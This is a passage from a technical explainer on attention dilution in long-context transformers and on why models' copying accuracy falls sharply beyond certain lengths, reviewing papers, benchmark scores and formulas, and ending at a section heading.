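A run of identical letters is hard to copy because no letter stands out. In a large collection, the right document may stand out clearly and still lose attention to thousands of wrong ones that each take a little. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find one document among 256. It identified the right one for 95.8% of web-search queries when the prompt held 500 documents, but for only 0.2% when it held 10,000. Dilution caused part of this drop, but the right document's attention scores also fell, and the larger collections contained more close competitors. Dropping all but 256 documents partway through the network removed most of the loss that dilution could explain.

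### The score lead needed at each length

Suppose the relevant token scores $d$ higher than each of $n-1$ distractors, which all have the same score. Softmax then gives it the weight

$$\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+n-1}$$

With a lead of 10, the relevant token gets as much attention weight as about 22,000 distractors combined. This gives it most of the weight in an input of 1,000 tokens but very little in an input of a million. The token keeps half the weight if its lead is $\ln(n-1)$, and 90% if its lead is about 2.2 higher.

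| Tokens | Weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for half the weight | Lead needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 13.8 | 16.0 |

Each tenfold increase in length therefore requires another 2.3 points of margin. The required margin grows slowly, but the model's weights are the same at every length, so the actual margin doesn't automatically grow to match. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists this growing requirement as one reason models use less of their context window than its nominal size suggests. Copying needs such a lookup for every token, so small amounts of misplaced attention can also add up.

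Real distractors don't all score the same, and the highest-scoring ones matter most. A distractor that scores one point below the relevant token takes as much attention weight as 8,100 distractors that score 10 points below it. A larger collection is more likely to contain such near matches by chance.

### Why the lead cannot grow forever

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution is unavoidable in an ordinary transformer if the input is long enough. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by at most $\delta$, then every token's weight satisfies

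$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n}\le\text{weight}\le\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

As $n$ grows, even the largest weight shrinks towards zero. The theorem's main step is to show that such a $\delta$ exists for every head in every layer:

- A finite vocabulary has a finite number of token vectors, which all fit inside a region of limited size.
- Feed-forward networks are continuous functions, so they map this region to another region of limited size.
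- An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and an average can't lie outside the region that contains them.

Queries and keys therefore have bounded norms, however long the input is, so their dot products are bounded too. RoPE doesn't change this, because rotating a vector preserves its norm. ALiBi escapes the bound because its penalty keeps growing with distance, but this protects attention to nearby tokens and makes a distant document harder to find.

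The theorem also assumes a fixed temperature, the number by which a model divides its scores before the softmax. It doesn't cover models that lower the temperature as the input grows, or attention that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero.

How soon dilution matters depends on the spread of a head's scores, $\delta$, which is limited by the size of the weight matrices that produce the queries and keys. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over all heads was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter model. With a spread of 5.7, no token in that file could receive more than about 7% of a head's attention. But the widest spread in the larger model was 32.7, enough in principle to keep nearly all the weight on one token among a billion. So although the theorem guarantees that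 dilution eventually occurs, some heads could avoid it within any context window in use.

They also trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Its attention visibly spread across more items as the sets grew.

This test doesn't isolate dilution, though. The values came from the same distribution at every size, so the two largest values are closer together in a larger set. The head also sometimes gave a wrong item the highest score. Lowering the temperature when attention was too spread out helped only slightly, raising accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. If the right item had always scored highest, sharper attention should have helped much more.

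### From 256 documents to 10,000

Gollapudi and colleagues built BlockSearch from Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 600 million parameters. Each document in the prompt has a random four-digit code, and the model answers a query by writing the code of the right document. They trained the model with 256 documents per prompt and tested it with up to 10,000, or about 950,000 tokens.

BlockSearch's design avoids unfamiliar positions and distances, a common cause of failure on long inputs. Position numbers restart at every document, each document has at most 300 tokens, and the query always begins at position 300, however many documents there are.

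For comparison, they trained a dense retriever from the same Qwen model on the same data. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into single vectors and picks the document whose vector is closest. It scores each document separately, with no softmax over the collection, so dilution among documents can't affect it. They also tested Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, with prompting alone. These are the percentages of queries for which each system put a right document first:

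| Documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch, MS MARCO (web search) | 95.8 | 75.2 | 43.8 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Dense retriever, MS MARCO | 95.5 | 75.2 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MS MARCO | 95.0 | 72.8 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 16.2 |
| BlockSearch, HotpotQA (questions with two right documents) | 97.0 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| Dense retriever, HotpotQA | 99.0 | 97.5 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 79.5 |

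On MS MARCO, the dense retriever also got much worse, so most of the decline on that test is not due to dilution. It probably comes from how the researchers built the collections. For each query, the full collection contains 24 documents chosen for their close resemblance to a correct answer. The smaller collections always include the correct documents, but the rest are picked at random, so a collection of 500 contains an average of only 0.25 of these lookalikes per query. From that size to the full collection, the number of documents grows 20 times, while the number of close competitors grows almost a hundredfold.

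Gollapudi and colleagues cite the Gemini result as a sign that the collapse isn't specific to their model, but harder competition could account for nearly all of Gemini's decline, because its scores stay within about four points of the dense retriever's at every size. HotpotQA gives much better evidence of a problem in the transformer, because the dense retriever still found a correct document for 79.5% of queries, while BlockSearch did so for almost none.

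### Inside layer 19

To see what went wrong, Gollapudi and colleagues examined the layer at which BlockSearch begins to settle on the first digit of its answer. This is layer 19 of 28, counting from 0. They measured how much of the layer's output vector came from the right document, how much attention that document received, and how often a head gave it the highest score. All the figures are for MS MARCO:

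| Documents | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right document's share of the layer's output | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Its attention weight in six retrieval heads | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Queries for which at least one head ranks it first | 98% | Not stated | 51% | 33% | 8% |
| Queries for which the model names it | 95.8% | 75.2% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |

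The whole output vector shrank by only 36% because the share from wrong documents' text rose from 0.28 to 0.87. The later layers therefore received a fairly strong signal about the wrong documents rather than a faint signal about the right one. The outputs for different queries also became more alike, although the model still gave 78 different answers to 100 queries.

At 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the model named it for only 18.8%. Dilution can produce this gap, because a document can have the highest score and still receive very little of the total weight. However, the 33% figure is generous, because the model may have no way to tell which head is right. Adding up the scores from all 16 heads put the right document first for only 6% of queries.

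Dilution also can't explain why the heads' rankings got worse. Softmax changes the weights but never the order of the scores. The fall from 98% to 8% therefore requires stronger competitors, a weaker score for the right document, or both. (One table in the paper gives nearly 100% at every size for this measure, which contradicts the detailed analysis.)

### Dilution or weaker scores?

Gollapudi and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in attention came from each cause. In the six retrieval heads, the odds of attention landing on the right document fell by a factor of about 2,800 as the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents. The larger collection would by itself reduce the odds by a factor of 20, which accounts for 3.00 of the total fall of 7.94 in the natural log of the odds. They attribute the other 4.94, a factor of about 140, to a lower score for the right document relative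 to the rest.

If the larger collection had reduced the odds only by that factor of 20, the right document would still have received about 19% of the attention at 10,000 documents, instead of 0.2%. The model answered 43.8% of queries correctly at 2,500 documents, where the right document received 10% of the attention. Dilution with a constant score lead would therefore have hurt retrieval without bringing it close to zero.

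The two causes are harder to separate than this calculation suggests. Using a factor of 20 assumes the added documents were typical, but many were close competitors for some query, so part of the remaining 4.94 may reflect tougher competition. But the right document's own score also fell sharply, with its best token going from 25.3 to 13.9.

Dilution may also cause that fall. BlockSearch processes each document separately, so a document's keys hardly depend on what else is in the collection. (Its code can change, but the researchers found that this made little difference.) If the keys stay the same and the score falls, the query vector must have changed. Earlier layers compute that vector partly by attending to the whole collection, so diluted attention there could produce a poorer query in layer 19. Gollapudi and colleagues didn't measure how much of the fall this explains.

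### Removing documents partway through

An intervention gives stronger evidence that the number of competing documents matters. Gollapudi and colleagues kept the same trained weights, but ranked all the documents by their attention scores at layer 16 and passed only the top 256 to later layers. At 10,000 documents, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 18.8% on MS MARCO and from 0.5% to 78.5% on HotpotQA, nearly as high as the dense retriever's.

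This procedure mostly removes weak competitors and keeps the strong ones. Removing thousands of less similar documents would have made little difference if BlockSearch had only confused the right document with a few lookalikes. The recovery also shows that the first 16 layers still had useful information about the right document, which remained after the cut for 96% of MS MARCO queries. The cut left 256 documents, so the later layers again processed the same number as in training.

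The researchers also tried two changes to the softmax, both of which required training a new version of the model. These are the scores with the largest collections (8,607 documents for Natural Questions and 10,000 for the other two):

| Version | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlockSearch | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Attention sink | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Scores multiplied by log *n* | 30.3 | 16.5 | 56.8 |
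| Top 256 documents only | 34.6 | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| Log *n* and top 256 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 72.5 |
| Dense retriever | 39.6 | 20.2 | 79.5 |

(The text of the paper differs from its tables by up to two points for some of these.)

An attention sink adds a constant to the softmax denominator, so that a head with no good match can have little effect. It reduces every document's weight by the same proportion, so it doesn't help the right one stand out.

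In the LIMIT test, each document lists the things one person likes, and a query might be "Who likes Joshua trees?" The combined version scored 13.5% with 10,000 documents, compared with 2.9% for the dense retriever and 0.1% for the original BlockSearch. But it scored 50.1% with only 46 documents, so the changes delay the decline without stopping it.

### Multiplying scores by log *n*

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) introduced the scaling method. Scalable-Softmax multiplies every attention score by $s\log n$, where $n$ is the input length and $s$ is a number that each head learns. The C-RASP[pos] framework assumes the same scaling without $s$. With Scalable-Softmax, a head can stay focused on a token at any length if that token's score exceeds the others by more than $1/s$, which is about 2.3 when $s=0.43$.

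Nakanishi first tested whether a model would learn such a rule on its own. The test used a 162-million-parameter transformer with a separate learnable multiplier for each input length from 1 to 1,024 tokens. After training, the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

The next test was to retrieve a seven-digit number from a sentence hidden in a long text. Models with Scalable-Softmax did this fairly accurately on texts about ten times their training length of 1,024 tokens, while the ordinary transformer failed on all but short texts. The comparison probably overstates how much Scalable-Softmax reduces dilution, because Nakanishi also changed RoPE's rotation speeds before the test, without further training. This change damaged the ordinary model even on short texts, so some of the advantage of Scalable-Softmax came from being less affected by it. Models that switched to Scalable-Softmax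 late in pretraining, or after it, gained less.

In BlockSearch, the scaling raised the right document's attention weight at 10,000 documents from 0.18% to only 1.9%. Multiplication raises every score, and the competing documents gained more in total than the right one did. The original model had a similar weight (1.8%) at 5,000 documents, and its accuracy there was 18.8%, close to the scaled model's 16.5% at 10,000. This suggests that the attention weight itself largely determines whether the model finds the document.

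No amount of scaling helps if a wrong document has the highest score. The same problem occurred in the flip-flop experiments, where some sharpened heads attended strongly to the wrong write instruction.

### Is log *n* the right amount?

Too much scaling is also harmful, since a head that always attends to a single token can't combine information from several. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the boundary between too little scaling and too much. In its simplest model, every token has a similarity of 1 to itself and the same lower similarity, $\rho$, to every other token. The scores are these similarities multiplied by $\gamma\log n$.

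The behavior changes abruptly at $\gamma=1/(1-\rho)$. Below this value, attention becomes uniform and each token turns into the average of all of them. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so attention does nothing. With $\rho=0.5$ and no residual connection (the shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output), one attention layer changes the similarity between tokens in a very long input as follows:

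| $\gamma$ | Similarity afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 1 | All tokens become alike |
| Exactly 2 | 0.8 | Tokens move closer together |
| Above 2 | 0.5 | No change |

The condition is the same as for Scalable-Softmax, because a token's lead over the others is $1-\rho$. Chen and colleagues also proved that log *n*, which they call the critical scaling, is the boundary when the similarities vary within a fixed range. Attention eventually becomes uniform if the scaling grows any more slowly, and each token attends only to itself if it grows any faster.

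The result depends on the best competitor staying a fixed distance behind. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, drops this assumption. In its model, the keys lie at random on a sphere in $D$ dimensions, so the keys closest to the query get closer as more are added. The critical multiplier is then proportional to $n^{2/(D-1)}$. Other researchers model the scores themselves as random numbers from a bell curve and find that the multiplier scales as $\sqrt{\log n}$.

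These laws can give very different results. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million doubles log *n*. With random keys spread over all 128 dimensions of a typical head, the multiplier would have to rise by only about 12%, but it would have to quadruple if the keys vary in just 11 dimensions. Bruno and colleagues conclude that the right scaling depends on how the competing scores are arranged. A trained model's keys are far from random, so neither theoretical model establishes how much the multiplier must rise in a real head.

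Some released models already scale their attention. Chen and colleagues say that Qwen (they cite the 2023 version) and SWAN-GPT, a 2025 long-context design, multiply scores by log *n*. YaRN, a method for extending RoPE models to longer inputs, uses the square of log *n*. Other Qwen models may not scale attention this way, since Gollapudi and colleagues added the scaling to Qwen3-0.6B themselves. It isn't publicly known whether the closed frontier models use it.

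### Attention with exact zeros

Another remedy is to replace softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens no weight at all. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, whose ALiBi models did well on the flip-flop task, examines one called α-entmax. It gives a token with score $z_i$ the weight

$$\max\bigl(0,\ (\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\bigr)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights add up to one. Tokens that score too low get exactly zero weight, so adding more of them doesn't change the other weights. With $\alpha=1.5$, the setting in the experiments, a token that leads all others by 2 points receives all the attention, however many distractors there are. With a million distractors, softmax would need a lead of 13.8 points to give that token half the weight.

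A fixed threshold can also discard tokens that the model needs. The range of scores tends to widen in longer inputs, which pushes more tokens below the threshold. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* therefore adds a version called ASEntmax, in which each head learns to rescale its scores according to the input's length and content. The learned scaling differed greatly between heads, and a plain logarithm fit many of them poorly.

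These are the percentages of correct answers on inputs much longer than those in training:

| Attention | Looking up stored pairs (1,024 times the training length) | Simple hidden-fact test (8 times) | Harder hidden-fact test (4 times) | Copying (64 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 85.5 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 26.7 | 75.2 | 14.8 | 95.8 |
| α-entmax | 9.3 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
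| ASEntmax | 95.3 | 97.4 | 25.4 | 86.6 |

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* used small models for the first and last tests and language models with 420 million parameters for the other two. Plain α-entmax can avoid dilution completely but did little better than softmax on retrieval, so a head also has to learn where to put the threshold. The zero for plain α-entmax on copying may be a misprint, because the same sequence of declining scores appears in the results for reversing a string. Even ASEntmax failed on most of the harder hidden-fact tests at only four times the training length, so removing dilution doesn't solve retrieval by itself.

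### Frontier models at a million tokens

Many developers test long-context retrieval with MRCR. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which the user makes several similar requests, and it must reproduce the response to a particular one, as LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* explains. The hardest common version has eight of these requests, or "needles".

Scores on this version changed quickly during 2026. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares models available in March, the coding website CodingFleet adds two later ones, and the programmer Simon Willison gives OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra, from September:

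| Model | Input length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Tasks that require a series of lookups seem to be harder. In GraphWalks, a model must trace connections through a network of links. According to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at a million tokens when it had to find the items that link directly to a given one. When it had to search outward through the network, its score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million.

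GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score is compatible with the theorem of Veličković and colleagues. A token with a lead of 16 keeps 90% of the weight among a million equal distractors, and at least one head in Gemma 7B already had a spread twice that large. The theorem implies only that the weight must fall at some length, which could be a billion tokens. It may not apply to GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI could be using scaled or sparse attention.

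Low scores don't confirm the theorem either. The theorem applies equally to every ordinary softmax transformer, so it can't explain why GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4, or why Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6. Training and test settings are more likely reasons. MRCR also requires a model to work out which of several similar requests the question refers to, and the model can fail at this even with perfectly focused attention.

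Results on simple tests may not carry over to realistic searches. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested MSA-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically for very long inputs. It is almost perfect at finding a single planted fact, but on MS MARCO it found the right document among 10,000 for only 16.0% of queries.

A product can also avoid the problem by searching its records instead of attending to everything at once. OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search earlier context windows for a requirement or a test result. The model then needs to attend only to the passages the search returns.

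## Why copying accuracy drops sharply at a certain length

Many models copy or transform strings almost perfectly up to a certain length, then fail on most longer ones. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* attributes this drop to a limit on the number of different outputs a transformer can produce. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute it to small attention errors that grow with length until they cross a threshold. The limit on outputs is far too high to explain the copying failures reported in the same paper, which probably come from fine-tuning on short strings. The error model fits most of its paper's data well, but several other formulas fit similar curves, so the fit doesn't establish the cause.

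### Counting the prompts a model can distinguish

A model that always picks its top-scoring token gives exactly one output for each prompt, so it can't produce more distinct outputs than there are prompts it can tell apart. The limit on fixed-memory models follows from the same reasoning, applied to the model's possible states instead of its prompts.

Suppose a prompt consists of $m$ vectors of $d$ numbers each. Every number lies between $-r$ and $r$, and the model can't distinguish values less than $\varepsilon$ apart. Each number then has at most $1+2r/\varepsilon$ distinguishable values, so the model can tell apart at most

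$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

prompts. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^n$ possible outputs of $n$ tokens. Some of them must be out of reach when

$$n>m\cdot\frac{d\,\ln(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V}$$

The limit on output length is therefore proportional to the length of the prompt. Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters uses vectors of 640 numbers. Each number can take about 22,000 distinguishable values, so it holds 14.4 bits, and a vector holds about 9,200 bits. A token from Gemma's vocabulary of 262,144 carries 18 bits, so the limit is about 513 output tokens per prompt vector. Past that limit, the maximum fraction of possible outputs that the model can produce shrinks by a factor of 262,144 with each additional token.

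*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proved a similar linear limit on how many input-output pairs a model can learn from a prompt.

### Searching for prompts that produce a given text

The linear limit covers soft prompts, which are made of vectors that an optimizer can set freely and that need not match any real token. Researchers can therefore test the limit by searching for a prompt that produces a chosen text. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They froze a model's weights and adjusted one or more prompt vectors until the model reproduced the text. With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens.

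The 2026 test used one to five vectors, with 20 target texts for each combination of text length and number of vectors. A search counted as successful only if the model then generated the whole text without an error. For each number of vectors, the success rate stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped. The length at which half the searches succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors, as the theory predicts.

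The limits below follow from the formula and the paper's measurements of each model, at 16-bit precision. The last two columns give the limit divided by the measured growth per vector for passages from books. The refined version accounts for models using only part of the available space and giving some tokens much more of it than others.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Limit, in output tokens per prompt vector | Limit ÷ measured | Refined limit ÷ measured |
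|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 513 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 836 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 1,003 | 14.1 | 7.9 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 1,100 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 1,630 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 1,975 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Pythia 1B | 2,048 | 2,234 | 7.8 | 4.6 |

This is fairly close for a limit based only on a model's dimensions, range and precision. But the size of the gap depends on the test, because a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists, and because some tests define success less strictly than others. The ratio for Llama 3.2 1B implies about 138 tokens per vector. Kuratov and colleagues fitted 448 per vector with the same model (7,168 tokens in 16 vectors), but they required only 99% of the tokens to be right and supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step.

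Random text is a better test of the limit because the count treats all sequences of tokens as equally likely. Models can guess much of a book passage from its context, so the prompt needs to supply less information. Kuratov and colleagues found that one vector held 512 tokens of book text in Llama 3.2 1B but only 316 tokens of random words. The amount of information was nearly the same, about 2,100 bits for the book text and 2,300 for the random words. A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers has 32,768 bits, so the model could use only about a fifteenth of them.

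### Does the limit rule out copying?

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* also illustrates a limit on outputs with models that abruptly fail at copying. The researchers fine-tuned each model on strings of up to 50 tokens, stopping when it copied every 50-token string perfectly or after 10,000 steps.

However, their formulas don't rule out copying at these lengths. A prompt for copying contains the string, so the prompt gets longer as the required output does. For a string of 100 tokens, the prompt has at least 101 vectors, and even Gemma's limit of 513 tokens per vector would allow an output of more than 51,000 tokens. The limit could rule out copying only if it fell below about one token per vector, which in these models would require vectors of at most two numbers.

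Real prompts consist of tokens rather than freely chosen vectors, so there are fewer possible prompts than the formula allows. But there are $V^n$ possible strings of $n$ tokens and the same number of copies to produce, so each copy has its own prompt as long as the model can distinguish the strings.

The paper also gives a limit for prompts of any length, and this is the one that the copying test is meant to illustrate. It is roughly proportional to

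$$\left(1+\frac{4r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

and so grows exponentially with the width of the model. For Gemma, the narrowest model in the table, it comes to more than $10^{2900}$ tokens at 16-bit precision. The precision in this formula refers to differences between whole prompts, and nobody has measured it. Even if $\varepsilon$ were as large as the whole range of the vectors, $2r$, the formula would still give more than $10^{300}$ tokens. It therefore can't explain a drop soon after 50 tokens, or at any length that a model will ever process. The paper leaves a numerical test of this limit to future work.

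This second limit also needs a stronger assumption about precision. As an alternative, the paper assumes that a model can't detect the deletion or duplication of a small enough fraction $1/p$ of its input tokens. For copying, this nearly assumes the conclusion. Once an input has $p$ tokens, the model can't detect the deletion of one, so it must give the same output for two strings that need different copies, and showing this requires no counting. Frontier models copied 3,000 random letters almost flawlessly in tests by Guo and colleagues, so if the assumption holds for them, $p$ must be larger than the number of tokens in those prompts.

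### The short training range

A more likely cause of the drop is that the models were trained to copy strings of at most 50 tokens. This is an inference from the formulas and other experiments, since the researchers did not vary the training length.

A limit on outputs depends on a model's width, precision and vocabulary, so longer training strings should not move it. In other experiments, the drop did move, coming between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens for the RoPE models that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on strings of up to about 1,000. The positional encoding matters too, since the Hard-ALiBi model of Jelassi and colleagues had no such drop up to 1,000 tokens after training on 50. These experiments used different models and strings, so a cleaner test would be to fine-tune the same models on strings of up to 100 tokens and up to 200 tokens and check whether the drop moves.

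This explanation also agrees with the theories of length generalization. Izzo and colleagues proved that simplified transformers generalize once the training strings are long enough to produce the internal behavior that longer strings require. According to Yang and colleagues, model size and the number of examples often do not determine whether a model generalizes to longer inputs.

Exact-match scoring would turn a moderate loss of per-token accuracy beyond the training range into a steep fall in the score. Suppose a model copies the first 50 tokens perfectly and has an independent 80% chance of getting each later token right. It would copy 33% of 55-token strings perfectly, 11% of 60-token strings and 1% of 70-token strings.

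### Errors that accumulate to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli studied commercial reasoning models, whose training range is unknown. They considered tasks that repeat a simple operation many times on a small set of tokens, such as reversing a list of digits. Their formula for accuracy comes from comparing the model with an imaginary one that never makes a mistake:

1. Before choosing each token, the real model's output vector differs from the perfect model's by some error vector.
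2. The real model picks a wrong token if the length of this error vector exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
3. The whole answer is correct if even the largest error vector in it stays below the threshold.
4. The largest error vector has $q$ components, which vary from one input to another as independent normal random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma c$, where $c$ is the length of the task.

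The main assumption, made in the fourth step, is that errors grow in proportion to length. Only a few tokens matter for each prediction, but the model also gives a little attention to the others. If the tokens come from a small set, the same small error repeats in the same direction, so the total error grows in proportion to $c$. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, and their total would grow only with $\sqrt{c}$. This is related to attention dilution, but the errors here come from slightly wrong attention scores.

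Accuracy is then the probability that the squares of the $q$ components add up to less than $\tau^2$. Writing $r=q\sigma^2/\tau^2$ for the noise rate gives

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ the lower incomplete gamma function. Raju and Netrapalli interpret $q$ as the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With $q=2$ the formula simplifies to

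$$\text{accuracy}=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

The table compares this curve, for $r=0.0001$, with the curve for a model that makes independent errors at a constant rate. That rate is about 0.46% per token, which makes the two curves equal at 100 tokens.

| Length | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
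| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Accumulating errors produce the flat start and steep fall. At very long lengths, though, accuracy falls more slowly than with independent errors, because a few inputs happen to produce unusually small errors. Doubling the length eventually divides accuracy by $2^q$, or 4 in this example. (The main text of the paper gives an exponent twice as large, which conflicts with the derivation in its appendix.)

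### Reversing lists

List reversal is the closest of the eight tasks to copying. The models received a list of digits and had to write its elements in reverse order, each on its own numbered line. They could reason first but not run code. Raju and Netrapalli typically tested 200 lists at each length. The fitted values of $q$ and $r$ imply these lengths:

| Model | $q$ | $r$ | 90% accuracy | 50% | 10% |
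|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2 | 0.000267 | 44 | 66 | 116 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.2 | 0.000227 | 48 | 72 | 126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8 | 0.00005 | 92 | 174 | 480 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, accuracy falls from 90% to 10% as the list becomes about 2.6 times as long. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the same fall would require a list 22 times as long. The formula matched all three models' results well, except that it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists.

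The formula described most of the results from about 200,000 prompts across all eight tasks. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the number of digits. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt specified a method, the results followed the formula, but the fitted $q$ was only 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

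The fits provide little evidence about the mechanism. The formula fits equally well on average if errors grow with $\sqrt{c}$ instead of $c$, so the data don't show whether errors add up or partly cancel. Raju and Netrapalli prefer linear growth because it makes the values of $q$ easier to interpret. They did not examine attention inside the models. For copying, the formula also lacks a term for repetition, so $r$ or $q$ would have to change to explain why frontier models copy repetitive strings less accurately than less repetitive ones of the same length.

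### Evidence against independent errors

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5% to 10% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, while the rest become more predictable as the text goes on. They therefore consider it too pessimistic to claim, as is common, that long outputs of this kind are bound to fail because independent errors compound from token to token. Their reasoning hardly applies to copying random strings, where every token depends on a distant one.

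On repetitive tasks, accuracy falls more sharply than the independent-error argument predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial models from 2025 on three kinds of task. The first, replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, is similar to copying because each output letter depends on a single input letter. The others were adding long numbers and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics that combine by fixed rules.

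With a 13-letter alphabet, accuracy on letter replacement fell to 50% at these string lengths:

| Model | Letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 |
| Grok 4 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 |

Each prompt contained ten problems, so a reply for 21-letter strings had 210 letters. This may be one reason Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell at much shorter lengths here than in list reversal.

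Hou and colleagues measured 19 accuracy curves for different combinations of model and task. For every curve, they rejected the hypothesis that errors occur independently at a constant rate. Accuracy fell to 50% at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 symbols. They then fitted four formulas that allow a sharper fall. All four fit the data about equally well and agreed on the 50% point to within 15%. The location of the drop is therefore well established, but its shape isn't enough to determine which formula is right, let alone which mechanism causes the drop.

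They conclude that errors at different positions influence one another, but the curves could arise without this. At a fixed error rate, errors that occur together make perfect outputs more common. If 100-token outputs contain one error on average, independent errors leave 37% of them perfect, while errors that always come in groups of ten leave 90% perfect. For accuracy to fall more sharply, the error rate per token has to rise with length, as it would if attention errors accumulated or the input lengths were unfamiliar.

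Hou and colleagues also propose a model from statistical physics, in which the correctness of each position affects all the others at random. The model reproduces the drop only if these effects stay equally strong as the output grows, whereas the usual scaling weakens them.

Splitting the task gives more direct evidence that the error rate per symbol depends on length. If every symbol had the same chance of error regardless of length, dividing a problem into parts would not help. When Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide Pauli strings into parts and solve them separately, the length at which accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Dividing the strings is itself a copying task, which the model did correctly in 99% of problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash divided them correctly in 98% of problems with two parts but only 76% with three, so for a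 weaker model the extra copying can cancel some of the benefit.

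## Adding position markers or a copy module

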